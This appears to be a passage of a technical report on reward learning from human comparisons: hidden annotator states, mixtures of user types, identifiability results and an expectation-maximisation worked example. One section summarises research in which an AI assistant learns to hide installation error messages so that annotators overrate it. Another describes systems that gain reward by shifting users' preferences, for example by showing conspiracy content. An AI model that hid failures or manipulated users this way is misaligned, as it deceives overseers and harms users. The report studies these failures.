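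## Hidden states that change during a trajectory

A person's tastes may last for years, but their mood, confidence or goal can change while they watch a single clip. Someone reading a long chatbot answer may like it at first, lose patience, then like it again before giving one overall verdict. Models that assign each user a fixed type cannot represent such changes.

### A reward that depends on a moving state

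*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) sets out a model for this situation. The states and actions that the agent sees still follow an ordinary Markov decision process. Alongside them runs a hidden reward-state u, such as the annotator's mood, which can depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode. At step h,

$$u_h \sim w_h(\text{history}, s_h, a_h), \qquad \text{reward}_h = r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h),$$

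where w is an unknown rule that generates the hidden state. The annotator gives feedback at p of the episode's H steps. With a single trajectory, the feedback is a noisy label, such as a yes or no, that depends on the reward at that step. With comparisons, two trajectories run side by side and each answer depends on the difference between their rewards. The usual comparison of two whole trajectories has p = 1, with the only feedback at the end.

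Kausik and colleagues proved that replacing the hidden state with its distribution given the visible history leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. The agent therefore needs only the expected reward as a function of that history and does not have to infer the annotator's mood. The agent could not fully recover the mood from the labels, because reversing the mood scale and changing the reward function to match would leave every label the same.

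This averaging works for returns but not for comparisons. Mixing answers from one annotator's good and bad moods distorts the Bradley-Terry fit in the same way as mixing answers from people with different values.

Kausik and colleagues avoid this problem in their guarantees by assuming that the visible history determines the hidden state exactly. This assumption suits a mood caused by the clip, but not a headache the annotator already had or a fixed user type, because people of different types can watch the same clip. Their model also has a separate hidden state for each trajectory, so it leaves out any irritation that carries over from the first clip to the second.

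### Why the policy needs a memory

Suppose someone wants a robot to vacuum until the doorbell first rings and to stay quiet from then on. The bell is silent at the first step and rings with probability 1/2 at each later step, whatever the robot does. An episode scores 1 if the robot follows the rule throughout and 0 otherwise.

A history-dependent policy can use whether the bell has rung earlier, so it can always score 1. A memoryless policy uses only the step number and whether the bell is ringing now. In a three-step episode, it can get the first two steps right. But when the bell is silent at the third step, the robot should vacuum if the bell was also silent at the second step and stay quiet if it rang then. Each case occurs in a quarter of all episodes, and the policy must act the same way in both, so it fails at least a quarter of the time.

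Kausik and colleagues used an abstract version of this task to prove that a memoryless policy can lose at least 1/4 per episode, or T/4 over T episodes. More data does not help, because the policy cannot express the right behaviour.

One remedy is to treat the whole history as the state, but the number of histories grows exponentially with episode length. With four states, three actions and ten steps, the two-door robot has up to 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, possible histories. The visible states are still Markovian, so a better method would learn the transition probabilities in the ordinary way and use the history only for the reward.

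### Feedback at every step or only at the end

How hard it is to learn such a reward depends heavily on when the annotator gives feedback. Kausik and colleagues illustrate this with a combination lock with H digits and A options for each. Entering a correct digit produces a click with probability q, but only if all earlier digits are correct. The hidden state is the sequence entered so far. They present the lock as a toy version of tasks such as finding a way through a maze or writing a proof while someone checks each step.

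If a lock has four digits with ten options each, and correct digits always click, someone who can listen at every digit can find them one at a time, in at most 10 attempts each and 40 in total. Someone who learns only at the end whether the lock has opened may have to try all 10,000 combinations. A fifth digit raises the maximum by 10 attempts in the first case and 90,000 in the second.

Feedback at every digit still requires far fewer attempts when the feedback is noisy. If a correct digit clicks only half the time, seven silent attempts rule out an option with less than a 1% chance of error. Trying every option seven times takes 280 attempts with feedback at every digit and 70,000 with feedback only at the end.

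Comparisons would do little better than these yes-or-no judgements of single attempts. Comparing two complete attempts tests only two combinations, so finding the right one could take about 5,000 comparisons even without noise.

Kausik and colleagues proved that with only a final label, the total loss of any algorithm on the lock grows at least in proportion to

$$\sqrt{A^{H}\,T}.$$

For the four-digit lock, this is 100√T, or an average loss of 100/√T per episode, up to a constant factor. The average therefore becomes small only when the number of episodes is well above 10,000.

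### The regret guarantee

The loss in these results is the cumulative regret, which is a different quantity from the regret of a segment. It adds up, over T episodes, how far the expected return of the policy used falls short of the best possible. If V(π) is the expected return of policy π and π\* is the best history-dependent policy, then

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_t)\right].$$

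The main algorithm, POR-UCRL, keeps a set of all the models of transitions and rewards that fit the data so far. In each episode it uses the policy that has the highest return under any model in the set. If that policy does well, little is lost. If it does badly, the result rules out the model that made it look good. With high probability,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \tilde{O}\left(\Big(pS\sqrt{HA} + \sum_{h} \sqrt{d_{E,h}\,d_{C,h}}\Big)\sqrt{T}\right),$$

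where S is the number of visible states, A is the number of actions, the sum runs over the p feedback steps, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning the transitions and would be exponential in H if the learner treated whole histories as states. The second is the cost of learning the reward, including how the hidden state affects it. Here d_C measures how many different reward functions the learner has to consider, on a logarithmic scale, and d_E, the eluder dimension, measures roughly how many episodes can still surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. Because the bound grows with √T, the average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The result is for labels on single trajectories, and it limits the amount of data needed, not the computing time.

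For the combination lock, this guarantee is weak even with feedback at every step. POR-UCRL learns the reward at each step separately, and the eluder dimension at the last digit is at least A^H, or 10,000. The algorithm does not use the fact that a click at the third digit is possible only after clicks at the first two.

GOLF, an existing algorithm, does better because it learns the value of each history and requires the values at successive steps to be consistent. Kausik and colleagues analyzed it with a new measure of how hard each step is once the errors at earlier steps are small. With feedback at every step, the lock has a dimension of A = 10 by this measure and at least A^H − 2 = 9,998 by the older measure for GOLF. With only a final label, both measures give at least 9,998. For practical systems, they recommend using one value network for all steps instead of a separate one for each.

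### From single trajectories to comparisons

Extending these algorithms to comparisons takes more than treating a pair of policies as one policy whose reward is the difference between the two trajectories' rewards. An algorithm for single trajectories would maximise this difference by making one policy as good as possible and the other as bad as possible. For the two-door robot, it would produce one policy that goes through a door, for an expected return of −0.11, and another that wastes all ten steps, for a return of −10.

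If people have to live with both policies, as when a chatbot offers its users two answers, the right measure is the average loss of the two:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_D(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V(\pi^*) - \frac{V(\pi_{1,t}) + V(\pi_{2,t})}{2}\right].$$

In the robot example, the loss stays at about 4.9 per episode however long training lasts. Kausik and colleagues proved that this approach fails in every task where some policies are better than others, and that using a better algorithm only makes the approach settle on the worst policy sooner.

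Their remedy changes how the algorithm chooses the pair:

1. Keep the set of models that fit all the answers so far.
2. List every policy that would be optimal under at least one of these models.
3. From this list, choose the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, meaning that the models disagree about it most.
4. Run both, ask for a comparison and update the set.

The list never includes a policy that is clearly bad. Suppose a policy on the list is in fact much worse than the best one. It is optimal under some model in the set, so that model and the true one give very different predictions of how the two policies compare. The best policy is also on the list, and the algorithm always runs the pair for which the models' predictions differ most, so the predictions for that pair must differ at least as much. The algorithm can therefore incur large losses only while its comparisons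 are still very informative.

With the model sets from POR-UCRL, the bound on Regret_D has the same form as the bound for single trajectories. The proof uses the fact that reward differences are not much harder to learn than the rewards themselves, since the eluder dimension increases by a factor of at most about nine. Unlike the results for POR-UCRL and GOLF above, this bound applies to trajectory comparisons.

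### Annotators who see only part of a trajectory

An annotator's answer can also depend on a guess about something the clip does not show. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watching a video sometimes approved of a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses annotators who see only part of each trajectory and compare what they believe happened. In one example, an AI assistant receives a reward of 1 for installing graphics drivers. It can then stop or try to install another package, CUDA, which adds 10 to the return if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also hide error messages, which lowers the return by another 1 if the installation fails. The annotator sees only a log.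 If the log does not mention CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or hidden a failure, for a return of −5.

The table compares each policy's true expected return with the return it appears to have, in two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time, and an annotator who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. In the second, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and the annotator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 90%.

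| Policy | Case 1: true | Case 1: apparent | Case 2: true | Case 2: apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The standard method learns the apparent returns, so in the first case it trains the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation because the policy looks better by making the annotator overestimate it. In the second case, the assistant should stop after the drivers, but stopping looks suspicious, so it attempts an installation that will probably fail. This is overjustification, which means sacrificing true return to avoid being underestimated. Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these problems must occur if what happened fully determines what the annotator sees and the policies that look best are not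 the ones that are best.

To correct for this, the learner would have to know what the annotator believes after each possible observation. Lang and colleagues collect these beliefs in a matrix **B**, with one row for each sequence of observations and one column for each sequence of states. Even with **B** known exactly and unlimited comparisons, the learner cannot distinguish the true return function G from any

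$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c \quad \text{with} \quad \mathbf{B}G' = 0,$$

where c is a constant and G′ is the return function of some reward. The condition means that G′ averages to zero under the annotator's beliefs, whatever the annotator sees.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same to the annotator whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. Both versions have a true return of 11. An annotator who considers them equally likely would give the same answers if the returns were instead 111 with messages off and −89 with messages on, but an assistant trained on those returns would switch the messages off. This ambiguity can therefore change the optimal policy, which potential shaping never does.

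A learner that knew the annotator's beliefs found the best policy in three of four small simulations, while the standard method found it in none. The comparisons left the returns ambiguous in this way in the one failure and also in one of the successes, which Lang and colleagues attributed to luck. They proved that small errors in **B** cause only small errors in the learned returns when no such ambiguity remains.

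Beliefs can also differ between annotators, which makes them another hidden context. These differences can look like disagreements about goals. Suppose two annotators share the rewards in the example and compare a silent log with one that shows a failed installation, worth −4. With β = 1, an annotator who assigns a 50% probability to a hidden failure prefers the silent log 88% of the time, while one who assigns it 90% prefers the silent log only 40% of the time.

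People can't realistically hold probabilities for every possible sequence of states, and developers can't realistically write them down, so Lang and Forré represent a belief as a list of features, such as to what extent the annotator thinks the ball was grasped. The ambiguity disappears if the annotator's beliefs across all observations vary in enough ways to cover every combination of features that can occur. The learner does not need the annotator's exact features, as long as a linear map can translate its own features into them. Lang and Forré suggest building such features from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the idea.

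In other cases the learner cannot see the relevant state, such as a user's goal or emotions, and has to infer it from what the user types or clicks. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) splits the resulting error in the reward into three parts, which come from having too few comparisons, an inaccurate model of how the hidden state changes, and a term added to stabilise the fit. Collecting more comparisons does not reduce the error from the inaccurate model.

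Their guarantee also requires the hidden state to forget its past quickly enough that errors in the inferred state do not build up. The condition is

$$(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1,$$

where κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two hidden states, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the distributions of what the learner observes in them. Both lie between 0 and 1. A passing mood can satisfy the condition. A fixed user type cannot, because someone of one type never turns into the other. That makes κ_P equal to 0 and the left side at least 1. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so learning about fixed types may still be possible by other means.

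### Preferences that the agent can change

In Kausik and colleagues' model, the annotator's hidden state at each step determines how that step counts. If the agent's actions affect that state, the agent can collect more reward by changing what the person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's cognitive state θ includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change θ.

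In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. At first Bob values each showing at −100. Once he has seen one he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each showing at +100. The total value of ten showings depends on which version of Bob does the valuing:

| Values that count | Ten showings are worth | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's values at the start | −1,000 | Never show them |
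| Bob's values at each moment | +800 | Always show them |
| Bob's values at the end | +1,000 | Always show them |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the second row, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Kausik and colleagues use an objective of the same form. The usual way of training chatbots on comparisons is closest to the third row, because people judge the answers after reading them. Under that objective, influencing Bob raises the system's score even in a single-step episode.

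Using the initial values does not solve the problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward, the system will keep him one. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial values pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

Planning only a short way ahead removes some kinds of influence and encourages others. It encourages clickbait, for example, which earns reward immediately but loses the user's trust later. But Carroll and colleagues proved, for a simple class of tasks with two reward functions, that a long enough horizon makes changing the person optimal if the agent can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than before it.

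They compared eight objectives and found that each either rewards questionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a looser rule that limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. The shift is measured against how those preferences would have developed under a baseline policy, and the suitable baseline depends on the person's culture and stage of life.

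A learner that accounted for all this would need a model of how its actions change people, which requires comparisons from the same person at different times. Even a perfect model would not settle which version of the person should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem welcome when the same numbers are given a different story. For example, Bob could be a pupil who hates piano practice until he learns to play.

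With anonymous comparisons, the learner may not detect that an annotator has changed. If half the labels come from Bob before his conversion and half from after it, they look exactly like labels from two people with fixed and opposite tastes.

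## What comparisons reveal about a mixture of user types

Bob's labels look like those of two people because nothing records who gave each answer or when. This missing information also makes it hard to learn about a population with several user types, which requires inferring how many types there are, what share of people belong to each, and each type's reward function. Even a single reward function is identifiable only up to certain transformations, and these ambiguities remain for every type. Whether unlimited data can determine the rest depends on which questions the annotators answer and whether the data link answers from the same person.

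### Three explanations for an even split

Suppose annotators compare a clip of the robot using the top door with a clip of it using the bottom door, and exactly half the answers favor each. At least three populations would produce this result:

- **Wavering:** everyone has the same tendencies, and each person picks either clip with probability 1/2 every time.
- **Divided:** half the people always pick the top door and half always pick the bottom door.
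- **Indifferent:** nobody has a preference, but the screen has only two buttons, so people press one at random.

A developer should respond differently to noise, a divided population, and an indifferent population. The developer can average out noise, but may need two policies for a divided population and may need to ask an indifferent one a better question.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly what such data leave open. In their model, a person of type z looking at a given pair may favor the first clip, favor the second, or have a "non-answer" such as a tie or a refusal. Let a(z) be the probability of a non-answer, and let m(z) be the probability of favoring the first clip minus the probability of favoring the second. Three numbers then describe the pair:

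$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m(z)], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}[m(z)], \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a(z)].$$

Here μ is the average direction of preference, τ is the lasting disagreement between types, and α is the share of non-answers. If people with a non-answer choose a button by a fair coin flip, the first clip wins a share (1 + μ)/2 of the anonymous comparisons. Unlimited data therefore reveal μ, but τ and α can take any values from 0 upwards that satisfy both

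$$|\mu| + \alpha \le 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \mu^2 + \alpha + \tau \le 1.$$

All three populations have μ = 0. The wavering one has τ = 0 and α = 0, the divided one has τ = 1 and α = 0, and the indifferent one has τ = 0 and α = 1. A clear majority narrows the possibilities only somewhat. If 70% of answers favor the top door, then μ = 0.4, and non-answers could still make up 0 to 60% of the total. The theorem applies to each pair separately and requires no assumption about how people score the items, so it holds for pairs of segments as well as single answers.

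The fair coin is a generous assumption, because annotators with no preference may favour one button. Suppose half the annotators have no preference and press the left button 80% of the time, while the other half have preferences split evenly between the two clips. The left clip then wins 65% of the comparisons, even though the annotators don't favour it overall. Saravanan and colleagues proved that even μ is no longer identifiable when the way people break ties is unknown. Showing each clip on a random side would remove the bias towards the left button, but not a habit of picking, say, the clip with more movement.

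### Repeated questions and a "neither" button

Asking the same person about the same pair twice and letting people decline to choose would separate the three populations.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | Share pressing "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Divided | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The two middle columns assume a forced choice. To see why repeats work, write an answer as Y = 1 if the person picks the first clip and Y = −1 otherwise. A person of type z gives answers that average m(z). If the two answers are independent once the type is fixed, their product averages m(z)², so across the whole population

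$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = \mathbb{E}[m(z)^2] - \mu^2 = \tau.$$

Equivalently, two different people disagree more often than one person disagrees with themselves, and the gap between the two rates is τ/2. If half the annotators pick the top door 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time, two people disagree 50% of the time and one person asked twice changes their answer 18% of the time. The gap is 0.32, so τ = 0.64.

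The independence assumption can easily fail. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes a wavering population look divided. A longer wait between the questions reduces this risk but gives people's tastes time to change. Also, as Saravanan and colleagues point out, τ measures every lasting difference between people, whether or not it reflects their values. Two annotators with the same reward function would contribute to τ if one judged clips by partial return and the other by regret.

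Letting people abstain reveals α directly, and μ as well, but not τ. A single "neither" button records ties and pairs that people can't compare as the same answer, so separating them takes two buttons, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017.

Saravanan and colleagues tested this on simulated pairs that looked identical under forced choice but called for different responses: averaging out noise, personalizing, or asking again. A rule that used only anonymous forced choices did little better than guessing, even with 512 labels per pair. Adding either repeats or abstentions resolved part of the confusion, but the rule needed both to identify all three cases reliably. The simulations follow the model's own assumptions, so they test the mathematics but not how real people answer.

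These remedies describe disagreement about one pair at a time, so they don't show whether the people who disagree about doors also disagree about noise. The learner needs that information to recover whole reward functions.

### Choosing among three clips

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, try to recover the whole distribution of preferences from one answer per person. They study one-step choices in which an item's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights β (not the noise parameter here) differ between people.

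Ordinary comparisons can completely fail to reveal the preferences in a mixture of user types. If half the population has weights β and the other half has −β, their Bradley-Terry probabilities for any pair add up to 1, so the population splits evenly on every pair. The data then look the same whatever β is, including β = 0, where every user is indifferent.

A third option can break the deadlock. Suppose a cleaning robot vacuums for two steps, one step or no steps in three clips of equal length. Each step of vacuuming is worth b to half the annotators and −b to the rest, and idling is worth 0 to everyone. Any two of the clips tie. In the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to three options, the probability of choosing a clip is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so the share of people who choose the clip with one step is

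$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{b} + e^{-b}}.$$

The share of people who choose the compromise is 33% when b = 0, 24% when b = 1 and 12% when b = 2. People with strong feelings in either direction rarely choose it, so we can infer how strong those feelings are from this share.

The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from earlier econometrics work by Fox and colleagues, states that one choice per person among three or more options identifies the full distribution of weights, including the number of types and their shares. It requires that people follow the formula above, that extreme weights are sufficiently rare, that the options people see don't depend on their tastes, and that the features can vary continuously in every direction around zero. When each state and action has its own reward, a clip's features are its visit counts. These are whole numbers, so the last condition fails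 and the theorem doesn't apply as it stands. The options would also depend on people's tastes if each annotator watched a robot trained on their own earlier answers.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with three simulated personalities choosing between short descriptions of behavior, such as "act wild and crazy". Two of the personalities were exact opposites, and each simulated person made one choice. With three phrases to choose from instead of two, accuracy for the opposite personalities rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both, while accuracy for the third fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Training with the true types known gave accuracies between 71% and 77%, so much of the information was still missing in practice. A choice among three carries more information than a choice between two in any setting, which may explain part of the gain.

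### When anonymous pairs are enough

The counterexample uses two groups of users of exactly equal size with exactly opposite weights. It shows that anonymous pairwise comparisons sometimes fail, not that they usually do, so it does not prove "the necessity of ternary preferences" that the paper's subtitle refers to.

Anonymous comparisons are usually enough to identify a mixture of two user types. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies two groups that each follow the Bradley-Terry model, with every item free to have any score. It proves that if there are at least five items, the comparisons "generically" determine both groups' scores and shares of the population. "Generically" means that the exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible populations, as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. The two opposite camps are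 one of these exceptions.

Five items matter because they give more equations than unknowns. Only differences between scores affect the answers, so with five items each of the two groups has four unknown scores. The share of users in one group is a ninth unknown, and the ten pairs of items give ten equations. With four items, there would be seven unknowns and only six equations. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote them as polynomials and used computer algebra to check that one particular population had exactly two solutions, the truth and the truth with the group names swapped. A theorem from algebraic geometry then extends this to almost all populations. By a similar argument, choices among three options are enough when there are at least four items.

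This result assumes two user types, so it can't be used to find how many there are. Zhang and colleagues left the case of more than two types open. If we count pairs and unknowns in the same way, three types would need at least seven items, which give 21 pairs for 20 unknowns.

Comparison data can reveal two separate sets of preferences even with no record of who answered, provided we assume a form for the noise. For a single Bradley-Terry type, log-odds add up, so if clip A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, A must beat C 83% of the time. Now suppose half the population values A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half is indifferent. A again beats B, and B beats C, 69% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time. If we assume each type follows the Bradley-Terry model, this shortfall shows that the data come from a mixture.

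But a single type would produce the same numbers if everyone valued the clips at 4, 2 and 0 and answered at random half the time. Both explanations give the same probabilities for every anonymous comparison, so the learner can choose between them only by assuming that such random lapses don't happen. Christiano and colleagues assumed that they do, at a rate of 10%. Asking the same person the same question twice would distinguish the two explanations. In both cases, two different people disagree about A and B 43% of the time. One person asked twice changes their answer 35% of the time if there are two types, but 43% if everyone has random lapses.

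The theorem also assumes that each item can have its own score, but clips that share steps share parts of their scores. Populations that obey this restriction take up no volume in the space of possible scores, so they could all be exceptions to the theorem. Short clips may also supply too few equations. Two-step clips of a robot that either vacuums or idles differ by at most two steps of vacuuming, so comparing them yields only two distinct probabilities. That is too few to determine two types' rewards and their shares, however many such clips people compare. Longer clips would supply more equations, but one would still have to prove that their solution is unique.

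### Two answers from the same person

With linked comparisons, the learner relies less on the form of the noise. With enough of them, it could learn each person's rewards separately, without a model of the population. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this requires at least as many different comparisons per person as the reward has parameters, which is unrealistic when the reward is a neural network.

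Learning about the population takes far fewer answers from each person. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study one-step choices by people who answer without error, again with rewards that are weighted sums of features. They assume that everyone's list of weights has length 1 and that the learner can ask about any combination of features. With one comparison per person, the learner can find the average weights but not how the weights vary, because two equal-sized camps with opposite weights again split evenly on every question. With two comparisons per person, the learner can recover the entire distribution. Roughly, the learner can use single answers to work out the average product of any odd number of weights, and pairs of answers from the same person to do the same for even numbers. A single question per person can be enough if it asks whether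 the person *strongly* prefers one item. The results for several comparisons per person also hold under Bradley-Terry noise.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reaches a similar conclusion for chatbots. No method in a broad class that includes most practical ones can consistently estimate the variance of a reward gap across user types from anonymous labels. If the data link two labels from each person, a learner can approximate it.

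The same idea extends to trajectories when each state and action has its own reward. The derivation below is this report's own and not a published theorem. For two clips, let x be the list of differences in their visit counts, so that the reward gap for a person of type z is x · r_z. With a noise parameter of 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives m(z) = tanh(x · r_z / 2). Suppose the same person also compares another pair of clips, with differences y. If the two answers are independent once the type is fixed, then

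$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_x, Y_y) = \mathrm{Cov}_z\!\left[\tanh\frac{x \cdot r_z}{2},\ \tanh\frac{y \cdot r_z}{2}\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathrm{Cov}_z\left[x \cdot r_z,\ y \cdot r_z\right].$$

The approximation holds when the reward gaps are small. Asking about the same pair twice gives the variance of one gap, and asking about two different pairs shows how their gaps vary together. A model with a separate distribution for each state leaves out these cross-moments, or averages of products.

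In the earlier example with three states, half the people value A, B and C at 1, 1 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 0 and 1. Suppose people compare one-step clips of these states and a neutral state N, which is worth 0 to everyone. A, B and C each beat N 62% of the time and tie with one another, so anonymous answers can't be used to tell them apart. Linking each person's answers reveals a difference, since about 39% of people prefer both A and B to N, but only 37% prefer both B and C. The covariances for these two pairs are +0.053 and −0.053, close to the ±0.0625 that the approximation predicts, and their signs correctly show that the same people tend to value A and B, but not B and C.

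Anonymous comparisons of two-step clips would also show a difference here, since AB beats two steps in N 69% of the time and BC 73% of the time. But both clips have an average value of 1, and their win rates differ only because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens for large gaps. A learner that assumes the wrong curve could misread this difference. The sign of the covariance between linked answers is safer because, with two types, it is correct for any curve on which the chance of being chosen rises with the reward gap.

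Linked answers have limits of their own:

- They reveal covariances only between reward gaps that clips can show. If the types differ by a constant added to every step, clips of equal length will not reveal it.
- The hidden context has to last through both comparisons and be the same kind of context that the learner cares about. A tired annotator may answer two questions carelessly in the same way, which looks like a shared taste.
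- Two answers about single states can miss patterns among three. In the earlier example with four types, every such pair of answers has a covariance of 0, so the learner needs a third linked answer or longer clips.

### Why types have no common scale

Suppose the learner has identified two equally large groups. One chooses the top door 88% of the time, which corresponds to a fitted reward gap of 2. The other chooses the bottom door 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1 in the other direction. The average gap favors the top door by 0.5, but this doesn't establish that the top door is better overall.

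But comparisons leave each group's scale tied to its noise parameter, just as they do for a single annotator. This is harmless for one group's policy, but for an average over groups, the relative scale can decide the result:

| Assumption | Top-door group: top minus bottom | Bottom-door group: top minus bottom | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups answer equally carefully | +2 | −1 | Top door |
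| The top-door group is three times as careful | +0.67 | −1 | Bottom door |
| Both groups care equally about the doors | +1 | −1 | Neither |

All three rows predict the same answers. Linking the comparisons made by the same person does not help, because even unlimited labels from every individual leave each person's scale unknown. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* avoids it only because its experts share a reward function.

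Results that recover an average reward rely on an assumption that fixes the scale. Ge and colleagues give everyone's weights the same length, as in the last row of the table. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* assumes equal noise, as in the first row. It proposes asking one member of every type about the same pair and keeping only the unanimous answers. If the types are equally common, the log-odds of a unanimous "top" against a unanimous "bottom" equal the sum of the types' reward gaps. In the door example, a unanimous "top" has probability 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24 and a unanimous "bottom" has probability 0.12 × 0.73 = 0.09. The log of their unrounded ratio is 2 − 1 = 1. If the top-door group were three times as careful, the method would still give 1, although the true sum would be −0.33.

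The noise level also affects methods that never separate the types. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives another example, with two equally common types. One type values three chatbot answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average. The standard pooled fit ranks the first answer above the second, but halving the noise parameter for both types, which makes their choices noisier, reverses that order.

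The learner also cannot infer annotation noise from how often people disagree alone, because disagreement can come from vague tasks or real differences in taste. For this reason, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does not treat its fitted preference scale as a measure of annotation noise.

A developer who wants to average rewards across user types needs a common scale, which has to come from outside the comparisons. One option is to use an outcome that everyone is assumed to value equally, such as a fixed sum of money, although rich and poor people may value it differently. The number of types, their shares and the best policy for each type don't depend on a common scale, because they stay the same when any type's rewards are multiplied by a positive constant. A developer can therefore give each user their own type's policy without deciding whose preferences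 are stronger.

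## Methods for recovering several reward functions

To give each user the policy for their type, a developer first needs a reward function for each type. Some methods learn these functions from linked comparisons and others from anonymous ones. Because anonymous comparisons limit what can be learned, methods that use them produce only a set of candidate rewards or reward components, then use a new user's own answers to choose among them.

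### Expectation-maximisation with three annotators

Expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method that Dempster, Laird and Rubin set out in 1977, can be used when both the annotators' types and each type's reward are unknown. It alternates between working out which type each annotator probably belongs to, given each type's reward, and fitting a reward to each type's labels in the standard way. Each step needs the other's result, so EM starts from a guess.

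The E-step calculates the probability that annotator i belongs to type k:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k\,L_{ik}}{\sum_j \rho_j\,L_{ij}}.$$

Here ρ_k is the type's share of the population, and L_ik is the probability that someone of type k would give all of annotator i's answers. The learner calculates L_ik by multiplying the probabilities of the individual answers, so it needs labels linked by annotator. The M-step then refits each type's reward by maximum likelihood, weighting every answer from annotator i by γ_ik, and sets each share ρ_k to the average of γ_ik across annotators.

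Suppose the two-door robot can also vacuum the room once it arrives. Each of three annotators makes three comparisons between the top and bottom doors and three between vacuuming and idling.

| Annotator | Chose the top door | Chose vacuuming |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Ben | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Cleo | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The starting guess is that the two types are equally common and both indifferent to vacuuming, and that type 1 picks the top door with probability 2/3 and type 2 with probability 1/3. A top-door choice is then twice as likely from type 1, and a bottom-door choice is twice as likely from type 2. Ada's answers give odds of 8 to 1 in favour of type 1, or a probability of 0.89. Ben's odds are 2 to 1, or 0.67, and Cleo's are 1 to 8, or 0.11.

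In the M-step, type 1's probability of choosing the top door becomes the weighted share of answers that favour it:

$$\frac{0.89 \times 3 + 0.67 \times 2 + 0.11 \times 0}{3 \times (0.89 + 0.67 + 0.11)} = 0.80.$$

The log-odds of 0.80 give a reward gap of 1.39. The same calculation for the other entries completes the round:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 0.56 | 0.44 |
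| Probability of choosing the top door | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Reward gap, top minus bottom | 1.39 | −1.10 |
| Probability of choosing vacuuming | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Reward gap, vacuuming minus idling | 1.13 | −0.82 |

The fit now links liking the top door with liking vacuuming, which the starting guess did not. In the next E-step, the probability of belonging to type 1 rises to 0.99 for Ada and 0.98 for Ben and falls to 0.001 for Cleo. Ben's type was unclear from his door answers alone, but his vacuuming answers make it clear.

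If the labels were anonymous, the learner would have to treat each answer as coming from a different person. An answer about vacuuming would then fit both types equally well, so the learner would assign both types the pooled vacuuming rate of 5/9 in this round and every later one.

EM never makes the data less probable from one round to the next, but it can stop at a poor solution if the starting guess is bad. For instance, if the two types start out identical, they stay identical. Small groups also cause problems. Type 2 soon consists of Cleo alone, and because her answers are unanimous, its fitted reward gaps grow without limit.

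### A few reward functions for many users

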